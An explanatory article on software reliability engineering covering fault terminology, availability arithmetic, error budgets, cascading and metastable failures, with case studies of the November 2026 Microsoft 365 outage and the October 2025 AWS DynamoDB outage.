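# Reliability engineering for software in production: graceful degradation, circuit breakers and error containment

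## What does it mean for a software service to be reliable?

Reliability engineering for software means keeping a running service useful to its users even when parts of it fail. A service is "in production" when real users, as opposed to testers, rely on it. A large service runs on thousands of machines, and at that size something is nearly always broken. Disks fail, network links drop messages, and engineers release programs with bugs. Because nobody can prevent every failure, much of the discipline concerns containment, which means keeping a failure in one part from spreading to the others.

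### One request through a shop

When a customer of an online shop presses "Buy", the browser sends a request to the shop's load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests over a group of identical web servers. One web server receives the request, looks up the basket in a database and calculates the total. It then calls another company's payment service to charge the card. Once the payment service confirms the charge, the web server writes the order to the database and sends a confirmation page to the browser.

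A dependency is another service or component that a program calls to do its work. The web server here has two, the database and the payment service. AWS's *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, separates hard dependencies from soft ones. A program stops when a hard dependency stops, but it keeps running without a soft one. Payment is a hard dependency of checkout. A panel of "customers also bought" suggestions can be a soft one, but only if the developers wrote the page to load without it.

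Engineers measure a service's availability, which is the share of time, or of requests, for which it works. They also measure latency, which is how long a response takes, and throughput, which is how many requests the service handles per second. Average latency can hide slow requests. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of a system that answered a typical request in about 50 milliseconds while 5% of requests took 20 times as long. Engineers therefore prefer percentiles. A 99th-percentile latency of one second means that 99% of requests finish within a second.

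Throughput can also be misleading. Suppose the shop's servers complete 1,000 checkouts a second, but each takes 40 seconds and every browser times out after 30. Throughput is high, but no customer gets a confirmation page, so goodput, the rate of work finished correctly and in time to be useful, is zero.

Reliability engineering also distinguishes a system's data plane from its control plane. The data plane serves ordinary requests, such as the purchase just described. The control plane changes the system's configuration and capacity, for example by starting an extra web server or giving the load balancer a new list of servers. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. Control planes tend to have more components and dependencies, so AWS expects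 them to fail more often than data planes. A shop is therefore much safer if its running servers can keep selling without the control plane than if it must start new servers before it can recover.

### Fault, error, failure

The engineering literature distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, though people use these words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect or other cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is wrong service that a user can observe.

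Suppose a programmer at the shop writes a pricing routine that subtracts the second voucher twice whenever a basket contains two. This mistake is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months until a customer enters two vouchers. The routine then runs the faulty line, and the web server's memory holds a total of €20 instead of €30. This wrong total is the error. If the customer closes the tab, it disappears without consequence. A failure occurs if the shop charges €20, because it has then delivered wrong service.

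According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error becomes a failure depends on the system's structure and behaviour. The structure may include a redundant part that catches the error, such as a second routine that recalculates a total and rejects a mismatch. The system's behaviour may also prevent a failure if it overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

The chain also runs from one component to the next. When the pricing routine returns €20, the routine has failed, but the shop has not. For the checkout program that receives the number, this failure is an external fault. It produces an error in the checkout program's state, which can lead to a failure there, and so on until a person notices. Containment means breaking the chain before it reaches users, or at least before it reaches all of them. A check on the total breaks it between error and failure. A circuit breaker, which is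 code that temporarily stops calls to a failing dependency, breaks it between one component's failure and the next component's error.

Real incidents are harder to sort into these categories. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, describe an outage of Google's payments system in March 2022. Engineers removed every use of a database field from the code, then deleted the field. But one part of the system received new releases slowly, and its live version still used the field. Customers could not complete transactions, and the organisers of a Pokémon GO event had to postpone it. The fault could be the deletion or the slow release schedule that left old code running. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, accept that the answer depends on who is asking. They define a fault as the "adjudged or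 hypothesized cause of an error" and say the concept is meant to stop an endless search for earlier causes, so naming the fault is partly a decision about what to fix.

Failures also differ in extent. The blast radius of a fault is the share of users, data or systems that it can harm. A bad memory chip in one of the shop's 20 web servers puts about one request in 20 at risk, but the same fault in the shop's only database server puts every order at risk.

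### The arithmetic of availability

Engineers usually express availability in "nines": 99.9% is three nines, 99.99% is four. A period of 30 days contains 43,200 minutes, and a service at 99.9% may fail for a thousandth of them, or 43.2 minutes. Google's *Availability Table* gives the allowance at each level:

| Availability | Failure allowed per year | Failure allowed per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours |
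| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.95% | 4.38 hours | 21.6 minutes |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 25.9 seconds |

AWS lists 99.95% as a common design goal for online commerce and 99.999% for cash machines.

Counting minutes of downtime works badly for a service that is rarely all up or all down. Google runs its services in many places at once, so some users are nearly always getting answers. Its engineers count requests instead, as Google's *Embracing Risk* explains. A service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day and has a target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them and still meet the target. Counting requests also gives more weight to busy periods, which matters because a shop loses far more orders in ten bad minutes on a Saturday afternoon than at 4 a.m.

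Hard dependencies pull availability down. If a request needs several services to work, and they fail independently, its chance of success is the product of their availabilities. TChannel's *Circuit Breaking*, part of the documentation for a protocol that Uber built for calls between services, has an example with 30 dependencies at 99.99% each:

0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.997

A request that needs 30 dependencies, each available 99.99% of the time, succeeds about 99.7% of the time if they fail independently. About three million out of a billion requests fail, which amounts to more than two hours of downtime a month, even though every dependency meets a demanding target. Adding up the unavailabilities (30 × 0.01% = 0.3%) gives about the same answer more quickly. The sum is also the worst case, in which no two dependencies are ever down at the same moment. If all 30 always failed together, the request would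 succeed 99.99% of the time.

The same calculation explains a common rule of thumb, that a hard dependency should have one more nine than the service that relies on it. A service with a target of 99.99% can fail for about 53 minutes a year. Five hard dependencies at 99.999% use up about 26 of those minutes, leaving about half the allowance for mistakes by the service's own engineers. Five dependencies at 99.99% would use up five times the allowance, even if the engineers made no mistakes.

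Redundancy raises availability. If either of two copies can do the job, the service is down only when both are. Two copies that fail independently and are each available 99.9% of the time are both down 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of the time, so the service is available 99.9999% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the two copies fail independently. Some causes hit both copies at once, such as a shared power supply or a bug in the software they both run. A second copy gives no protection against the voucher bug, for example, because both copies contain it. If a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down together for at least 0.01% of the time, and availability is about 99.99%. That is a hundred times the downtime calculated with the simple formula.

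According to Walcer and colleagues, Google's network used the same model and version of one device throughout in March 2020, when a change in traffic patterns triggered an undiscovered bug and caused a substantial regional outage. The outage wasn't total because Google had several network backbones, and engineers could send the high-priority traffic over one that still worked.

Even independent copies help only under certain conditions. *When Redundancy Actually Helps* (Brooker, 2019) gives four, drawing on experience at AWS, where the virtual disk service took more than two days to recover fully from a disruption in 2011. The second copy must not add so much complexity that it reduces availability more than it improves it. The system must also be able to run on what remains after a loss, reliably identify the healthy copies, and return to full redundancy afterwards. Identifying the healthy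 copies is difficult because different parts of a network often disagree about which machines are healthy, and switching to a broken copy makes matters worse. The formula for two copies doesn't account for these conditions, so its result is best read as an upper limit.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

A service-level objective (SLO) is a stated target for reliability. The shop's SLO might be that 99.9% of checkout requests over four weeks get a correct answer within one second. A service-level indicator is the measurement used to check the target, in this case the share of checkout requests that got a correct answer within one second. A service-level agreement is a contract with customers that sets consequences, such as a refund, for missing the target.

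Google's site reliability engineers, who run its services, argue that 100% reliability is the wrong target. One reason is that customers would not notice the difference, since someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot distinguish a service at 99.99% from one at 99.999%. Another is that Google reports that one further increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. The gain is often small. For a service with $1 million in revenue, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900 if every request has equal value. Google's *Implementing SLOs* adds the argument that probably matters most in practice. Change is the largest single source of outages, so a team that had reached 100% and wanted to stay there could never update its service again.

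The error budget is the difference between the target and 100%. A service with a target of 99.9% and 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and a single outage that fails 1,500 uses half the budget. Companies tend to judge developers by how fast they release features and reliability engineers by how rarely the service breaks, so the two groups come into conflict over releases. The error budget resolves this conflict by letting developers release as long as some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop for a while and the team works on testing and repair. Outages that the team did not cause, such as a network failure, also count against the budget. The scheme is effective only where the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch, as Google acknowledges.

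Users can also come to depend on more reliability than a service's target specifies. Chubby, an internal Google service that many others depend on, exceeded its objective by so much that other teams began to assume it would always be available. According to Google, its engineers responded by occasionally taking it down on purpose.

The case against aiming for 100% reliability is strong for a shop or a video site, but it has limits. The comparison with an unreliable phone fits scattered errors, where a customer just presses the button again. It fits a 43-minute blackout much less well, even if the same number of requests fail. A count of failed requests also doesn't reflect how bad each failure is. Google contrasts a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In the second case, its engineers would take the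 whole service down until they had fixed it, giving up availability to protect users' privacy. The argument that users won't notice occasional failures doesn't apply at all to a pacemaker or a car's brakes.

### Fewer, smaller, shorter

The harm failures do over a year is roughly their number, times the share of users each one reaches, times how long each one lasts. Engineers can reduce any of the three. Testing and careful releases make failures less frequent. Isolation limits how many users each failure reaches. For example, a company can split a service into cells, which are complete, independent copies that each handle only some of the customers. Good monitoring and a quick way to undo a change make failures shorter.

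Having fewer failures, repairing them faster and limiting how many customers they reach can substitute for one another. Three complete outages of 20 minutes add up to an hour, which breaks a yearly availability target of 99.99%. If each had reached only a fifth of the customers, the total would count as 12 minutes and the service would meet its target with the same number of bugs and the same repair times. AWS considers it unrealistic to eliminate all failures in large systems, and its guidance treats detection time separately from repair time, since nobody starts to repair a failure until somebody or something has noticed it.

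### Where the field came from

The idea of redundancy is older than electronic computers. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended having separate computers do the same calculation, preferably by different methods, which guards against shared faults. The first electronic machines had such unreliable parts that their builders ran circuits in pairs and compared the results, or in threes and took a vote. According to Avižienis and colleagues, John von Neumann and others worked out in the same years how to build reliable logic from less reliable components, and in 1967 Avižienis combined the practical techniques and the theory into the concept of a fault-tolerant system. The definitions of fault, error and failure grew out of the work of professional committees formed in 1970 and 1980.

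Internet companies had to keep their services available while constantly changing them. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jim Gray had advised anyone who wanted availability to install proven hardware and software and then "leave it alone". Netflix could not do this because, according to InfoQ's *Chaos Engineering*, its engineers were changing code and settings in production hundreds of times a day. Michael Nygard's *Release It!* (2007) addressed programmers in that position, and its vocabulary, including "circuit breaker", spread into widely used software. TChannel's engineers credit the book and Hystrix, a Netflix library, as the source of their terms and ideas.

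Google's engineers had called their work site reliability engineering for more than a decade when *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) explained their methods, including error budgets, to a wide readership. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a complete rewrite, followed in October 2026. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* page lists the value of reliability, the cloud and the impact of AI among the new subjects in this edition. The second edition also includes a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

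## How does one failing part bring down a whole service?

In a cascading failure, each part that fails makes the others more likely to fail, mainly in one of two ways. Its work can move to other parts and overload them, or the programs that call it can use up their own resources while they wait for an answer. The formula for two redundant copies doesn't apply here because it assumes that they fail independently.

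### Load that moves to the survivors

A hypothetical service has 100 identical servers, each running at 75% of its capacity, so it has 75 servers' worth of work to do. If 14 servers fail and the load balancer spreads the work over the other 86, each runs at 75 ÷ 86, or 87%. If traffic rises by 15% while all 100 servers are running, each runs at 86%. The service can absorb either event.

If both happen on the same day, 86 servers have to do 86.25 servers' worth of work:

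75 × 1.15 ÷ 86 = 100.3%

Every remaining server is now slightly over its limit, and each further loss raises the load on the rest. With 80 servers left, each would have to run at 108% of its capacity. That rises to 144% with 60 left and 216% with 40 left.

Overloaded servers often fail many more requests than they would need to refuse to stay within capacity. Even an overload of 0.3% can therefore do harm, although refusing three requests in every thousand would be enough to relieve it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example in which one cluster, or group of servers, handles 1,000 requests a second until another cluster fails and the load rises to 1,200. The surviving cluster's servers then run out of resources, crash or answer too late, and the number of successful answers falls well below 1,000 a second.

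Overload makes a server less efficient. Each request takes longer, so more requests are open at once, and they use memory that would otherwise be available for the cache, a store of recent answers that reduces the need to query the database. More requests then go to the database, which slows down as well. Eventually the server is too busy to answer its health check, a small test request that the load balancer relies on to determine whether the server is working. The load balancer then takes the server out of service and sends its traffic to the others. According to Google, engineers are unlikely to work out the whole chain during an outage, particularly if different teams own the server and the database.

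Overload can also spread between clusters. When one cluster's servers crash, the load balancer sends their requests to other clusters. It does this so quickly that the overload can reach the whole service within a couple of minutes.

Spare capacity makes a cascade less likely. Suppose each cluster fails at 5,000 requests a second and the service receives 19,000 at its peak. Four clusters can handle that load, so a company that wants to survive the loss of any two runs six. If two fail, the other four each receive 4,750 requests a second and keep working. If a third fails, the remaining three receive 6,333 each and all of them fail. Google therefore recommends planning for spare capacity but doesn't regard it as sufficient protection.

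### Requests that wait

The second kind of cascade needs no extra traffic. Many web servers handle requests with a fixed number of threads, each of which works on one request at a time. Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, gives the number of threads that a server needs on average:

requests in progress = arrival rate × time each request takes

Suppose one of the online shop's web servers has 200 threads and receives 100 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second. On average, 100 × 0.1 = 10 threads are busy and 190 are idle.

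Suppose that 20 of those 100 requests call the payment service, and the payment service hangs, accepting each call but never answering. The web server waits 30 seconds before giving up. By Little's law, these requests alone need 20 × 30 = 600 threads. The server has only 200, and 20 more get stuck every second, so all of them are stuck in about 10 seconds. After that, even a customer who only wants to view a product waits or gets an error, although that page doesn't use the payment service.

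By a rough calculation, the 80 requests a second that don't involve payment still need only 8 threads, but the other 20 would need 600. The server has 200 threads for a load that needs 608, so it can take on about a third of its requests. About 26 requests a second succeed, and 74 fail.

A slow dependency can do several times as much harm as one that has crashed. If the payment service had crashed and returned an error at once, the same 20 checkouts a second would have failed, but each would have released its thread almost immediately, and the other 80 requests would have succeeded.

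Google gives a more extreme case. Ten servers have 1,000 threads between them and receive 1,000 requests a second, which normally occupy 100 threads. Part of a database then becomes unavailable, and 5% of requests never finish. The servers wait 100 seconds for each, so those requests need 5,000 threads. By Google's calculation the servers can handle only 19.6% of requests, and a problem that affected one request in 20 produces an error rate of 80.4%. (The true rate is slightly higher, since a twentieth of the requests that do get a thread also hang.)

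This problem is also hard to see in average latency. If the servers in Google's example had enough threads, the average would be about five seconds, even though 95% of requests would still take a tenth of a second. Google advises engineers to return errors early when a dependency is unavailable and avoid timeouts hundreds or thousands of times longer than a normal response.

Waiting can also turn a soft dependency into a hard one. The shop's page may load when the "customers also bought" service returns an error, but hang when that service doesn't respond. Developers who test only the first case will miss the second, so Google recommends testing both.

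Open requests use memory and network connections as well as threads, and any of these can run out. A shortage can also spread between programs that call one another. If every thread on server A is busy, a request from server B has to wait, and it holds one of B's threads while it waits. A server whose threads are all stuck may then fail its health check. The load balancer removes it and sends its traffic to other servers, which starts the overload described in the first example.

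### What sets off a cascade

Most of the triggers Google lists are ordinary events. Engineers restart too many servers at once to install an update, or take a cluster out of service for maintenance. A new version of a program needs more processing time per request. Usage grows over several months and nobody adds servers. Users of a photo service upload larger pictures, so each request needs more resources. A restarted server begins with an empty cache and has to do more work for every request. A team may rely on spare processor time on shared machines and lose it when another team starts a large job. Less commonly, a request can contain something that crashes any server that tries to process it. Google's engineers call this a "query of death".

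Because many of these triggers are changes, Google advises engineers facing a cascading failure to check for recent changes and consider undoing them. This advice is sensible but doesn't help when the harmful change is months old.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email and calendar service behind Outlook for businesses, lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to the company's network gateway servers, which receive customers' connections and pass them on to Exchange Online and other Microsoft 365 services. The report attributes the outage to a hidden defect exposed by a combination of three ordinary conditions.

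The defect dated from July, when a fix for Microsoft's gateway servers introduced a mistake in how a Windows process handled incoming connections. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, described the history in a statement that Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) printed in full. Under certain loads, threads in the process competed for a lock, which lets only one thread at a time use a shared resource, and requests piled up until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests used a different mix of traffic and concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. The company released the change in stages over several weeks but saw no problems for more than three months, too late for the staged release to catch the defect.

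Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems so that services can move from one to the other when something goes wrong. At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused requests to Teams, the chat and meeting service, to time out. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that Teams automatically switched to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. The switch worked as designed, but it added load to that gateway and changed its mix of traffic.

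Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Microsoft attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day in Lamanna's statement of 16 November, but to planned maintenance in its final report of 20 November. In both accounts, the missing capacity was harmless on its own.

At 16:20 UTC, about 15 hours after the Teams switch, North American traffic was at its peak and gateway servers began to freeze. Microsoft's traffic management system redirected users of the frozen servers to working ones, which then carried more load and were more likely to freeze too. In less than two hours the defect had affected servers across the fleet, and at the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive. Lamanna gave that figure without naming a region, but El Cronista (2026), summarising the final report, applies it to the servers in North America.

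The outage resembles the example of the 100 servers, except that the service in the example runs out of capacity. Microsoft maintains that its gateway had enough capacity for all three conditions at once and would have coped without the defect. The July change had lowered the load at which a server froze, and because the tests had missed this, Microsoft overestimated its spare capacity.

Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of "capacity units" and groups these into regions. The bulkheads between them are limits meant to keep trouble in one partition from reaching the next. Lamanna wrote that the bulkheads did not stop the cascade because of "a separate issue", which he did not identify. The final report is more critical of the design and concludes that the "regional failure zones are too large", as quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage*.

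Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to the other gateway, so they recovered earlier. Exchange Online could not, and features that relied on it in other products also failed. For example, Teams calendars did not work, although meetings mostly did. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting, and the Microsoft 365 connectors of OpenAI and Anthropic returned errors.

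Microsoft's engineers took hours to understand the failure. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) reports, from the company's public updates, that Microsoft first suspected too much traffic, then found that demand had not surged and that the real problem was missing servers. It next suspected the component that processes health check results. According to El Cronista's timeline, the engineers had ruled out a traffic spike by 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began. The cause of a cascade is typically hard to identify because the surviving servers are overloaded whether traffic has risen or capacity has fallen. Diagnosis was harder still because information was scattered across more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats. An internal memo later compared the response to a "fog of war".

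Recovery was slow even after engineers had identified the defect. When a server came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed it and it froze again. Microsoft's automatic recovery tools were not designed for a failure this widespread, and its usual rollback methods could not quickly reverse a change from July. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and return it to use. They worked on large groups of servers, sometimes more than half of a region at once. By 7:20 UTC on 13 November they had reversed the faulty change on part of the gateway, and the impact on users ended at 16:10 UTC.

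The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. For a customer without email throughout, that is almost three times the downtime that a 99.9% target allows in a year. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, partly because it extended the delivery retry period from 24 to 48 hours. It also ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft has promised to make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity, distribute traffic differently and change how Teams responds to a failure. The work will run into 2027, and some of it has no date yet, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). These changes would do more to limit the spread of a defect than to find it sooner. That seems a reasonable priority, since neither load tests nor a staged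 release caught the July defect.

Microsoft also declared an internal emergency, a "Code Red". Netzwoche's *Microsoft ruft nach M365-Ausfall "Code Red" aus* (2026), citing memos seen by Reuters, reports that the aims include a way to relieve overloaded systems, stronger separation of traffic by region and faster recovery. Microsoft wants to be able to resolve major disruptions worldwide within an hour. In a separate recent incident, however, an urgent correction took five to six days to reach all of its servers.

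## Why can a service stay down after the cause is gone?

Microsoft's gateway servers froze again after restarting partly because the July defect was still in them. But some services stay down even when nothing is left to repair. In a metastable failure, feedback within the system keeps the service degraded after the original trigger is gone. Every machine may be working and customer demand may be back to normal, yet almost no requests get a useful response.

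### Stable, vulnerable and stuck

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern, using examples from years of running large systems. A service in the stable state has so little load that it recovers from any temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state it also works normally, but a temporary overload can start a feedback loop. If the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, the service enters the metastable failure state and stays there after the overload ends.

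Bronson and colleagues consider the loop, not the trigger, to be the root cause, since many triggers can start the same loop. Facebook's *Solving the Mystery of Link Imbalance* describes an early case that supports this view, a fault in which traffic spread unevenly over network links. A large data transfer, a hardware failure or a spike in database queries could set it off, so preventing any one of these would have left the loop in place. The fault continued after the trigger was gone, and when engineers took an affected link out of use, the problem often moved to another.

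Retries can form such a loop. If a queue grows so long that clients time out, they resend their requests, which makes the queue longer. The server stays busy, but its goodput is zero. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) calls this state "Up, but down".

Features that make a service efficient often also make it vulnerable. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 a second, because only 300 of them reach the database. If the cache suddenly empties, all 3,000 reach the database, which slows down so much that the web servers time out before its answers arrive. In many designs the web servers also store those answers in the cache, and after a timeout they have nothing to store. The cache therefore stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

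The owner could avoid this risk by limiting the service to 300 requests a second or buying ten times the database capacity, but few would pay for that. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible. Ordinary measurements also lead engineers further into it. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, which looks like an improvement until a small outage turns into a retry storm. Brooker's main criticism of the 2021 paper is that it overstates its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about such problems.

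### Twenty-two failures at eleven organisations

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how common metastable failures are. They looked for a temporary trigger, a feedback loop that outlasted it, and typical remedies such as heavy cuts in load. They identified 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable.

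Failures that outlast their cause can be sorted into four classes by whether the trigger adds load or removes capacity, and whether the feedback that sustains the failure adds load or removes capacity.

| Trigger | Feedback adds load | Feedback removes capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in load | Requests time out and clients retry them | Waiting requests fill the memory, and the server spends its time managing memory |
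| Loss of capacity | A database slows down briefly and clients retry | A cache empties, and the overloaded database cannot refill it |

Retries kept the outage going in more than half of the public cases. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' mistakes, such as a bad configuration, and about 35% of the cases involved a surge in load. Most outages of known duration lasted hours, commonly four to ten, and the longest lasted more than three days. Engineers cut load directly in over half of the cases.

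These percentages describe severe outages at organisations that publish reports, and Huang and colleagues used their own judgement where a report was vague. One of their cases, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity, doesn't quite fit the definition. It recovered by itself once the trigger had gone, so it was in the stable state all along.

The boundary of the stable state follows from how much the feedback can multiply the load or divide the capacity:

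guaranteed recovery if normal load < normal capacity ÷ (largest load multiplier × largest capacity divisor)

If clients retry at most twice, each request can arrive three times. The service is then certain to recover if it has lost no capacity and its normal load is below a third of that capacity. If clients retry without limit, recovery isn't guaranteed at any load.

Above the boundary, small differences can determine whether a service recovers. Huang and colleagues ran a database on three servers that completed about 6,200 requests a second. Clients timed out after three seconds and retried up to four times. When the researchers cut the main server's processor capacity by 80% for 10 seconds, the database never recovered. Clients made up to 20,000 attempts a second, and only about 600 succeeded. The database did recover from a 9-second cut of 80%, from a 10-second cut of 78%, and from the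 original cut when the normal load was about 30% lower.

### A retry storm in numbers

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates the tipping point in a simpler system. A server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients send 30. A program acting for the clients resends every unanswered request every four steps, without limit. A small surge in requests briefly disrupts service, but after a larger one the backlog grows forever and goodput collapses, even though the clients have gone back to sending 30 requests per step.

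A rough calculation with the same server shows the difference. The server handles 35 requests a step in order of arrival, so a new request waits four steps if 140 others are ahead of it. Suppose the clients send 60 requests a step for four steps. The backlog grows by 25 a step and reaches 100, but no client has waited long enough to retry. When the clients return to 30 a step, the server can handle five extra requests a step and clears the backlog in 20 steps.

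If the surge lasts eight steps instead, the backlog reaches 200, and a new request waits nearly six steps. After waiting four steps, the program sends a second copy. Each new request now enters the queue twice, so the server receives 60 requests a step but can handle only 35. The backlog keeps growing, and once the wait exceeds eight steps, each request arrives three times.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace the failure to parts that each stabilise themselves but destabilise one another. The server works through its queue, while the program calling it resends requests that haven't been answered. Either would recover from a shock if the other were working normally, but the program's retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server's answers to old copies of requests don't satisfy the requests still waiting.

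In one formal model, each part of the system has a number that measures its distance from a good state. For a server, it is the number of queued requests beyond what the server can handle in one step. For a program that retries requests, it is the number of unanswered requests beyond a normal level. A part's own actions never raise its number. The system has a "metastable fault" if its parts form a cycle in which each can raise the next one's number, or fail to lower it when it is above zero. In this model, a metastable failure provably can't occur without such a cycle.

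Whether the service stays down depends on both the cycle and scheduling, which is the order and timing of the parts' actions. The simulated system schedules badly in two places. The program resends requests at fixed intervals however long the queue is, and the server treats an old copy of a request just like a new one.

Their preferred remedy is to keep original requests and retries in separate queues and serve the originals first. In the example with a backlog of 200, new originals then use 30 of the server's 35 units per step, and the other five clear the waiting originals in 40 steps. After that, no request waits long enough to cause a retry, and the server can clear the leftover retries. Increasing the delay between retries also breaks the loop, but it makes customers wait longer.

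This remedy takes little work to implement, but the simulation favours it by giving the queue unlimited room, so the server never loses an original request. A real server with a full queue drops some originals, and a retry may then be the only copy left. The server must also be able to recognise retries. Brooker doubts that many systems can rank their work by importance, but separating originals from retries requires much less than a full ranking.

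### Is metastability just overload?

Huang and colleagues define a metastable failure as an overload that sustains itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this definition describes symptoms and misses cases that look different. Their main example comes from a large gaming platform, where a program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. After several servers crashed, the rest were too busy to send the regular "heartbeat" messages that showed they were running. The manager put them to sleep and woke others. Sleeping took effect faster than waking, so the newly woken servers were overloaded and missed their heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

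Someone looking only for high latency and low goodput might well miss this failure. But overload is still a step in the loop, so the case is better evidence against the old list of symptoms than against overload as a cause. The newer account is more useful for choosing a repair. The researchers used it to arrive at a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacement servers have had time to wake, and they proved that this version recovers under stated assumptions.

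### Finding the danger in advance

Simulation can help engineers find dangerous settings before an outage does. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients timed out after five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server stayed stuck for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation if its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered if the queue could hold only 35.

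A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times the timeout, so the server mainly processes requests from clients that have given up. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the timeout. A service running at half of capacity is therefore not guaranteed to recover. With five retries, each request can arrive six times, and by the formula above, recovery is guaranteed only below about 1.7 requests a second. Above that rate, the queue limit can determine whether the service recovers.

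Isaacs and colleagues use a mathematical model to search thousands of settings quickly, then check the suspicious ones with simulations and finally with tests of the real service. They acknowledge that the predictions have little practical value until such a test confirms them.

Definitions still differ on whether a metastable state has to last forever. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the 2026 simulation, proposes a strict test. One copy of a system starts normally, another starts in a shocked state, and both receive the same input. The shocked state is metastable if, for some input, their outputs never stop differing. In one example, a server handles three requests a round and three retries replace them, so the queue never empties even if customers send no new requests.

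*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that includes chance and a limited number of retries. In this model, a full queue always drains eventually, but that can take an extremely long time. The paper calls a system metastable if it quickly settles into one of several groups of states and then very rarely leaves that group. This definition seems more useful in practice because it comes with an estimate of the recovery time, which engineers can compare with the length of outage they are willing to risk.

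### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) shows how a fault that engineers repaired in less than three hours led to an outage that lasted fourteen and a half hours.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of load balancers. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the failure of one doesn't stop the updates.

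That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, the Planner had written many newer plans and a second Enactor had applied the latest. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it replaced the latest plan with its old one. The second Enactor was running a routine clean-up of very old plans, and it deleted the plan that had just come back into force. DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any servers, and no Enactor could repair it because the records were inconsistent. Running redundant Enactors had made this race possible.

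Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 am and manually restored all the addresses by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am. But EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, didn't recover.

EC2 manages its physical servers with DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM). DWFM holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the outage began. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, DWFM tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, and DWFM queued new attempts. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse".

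AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected DWFM machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am, DWFM had a lease on every server, three hours after the database recovered.

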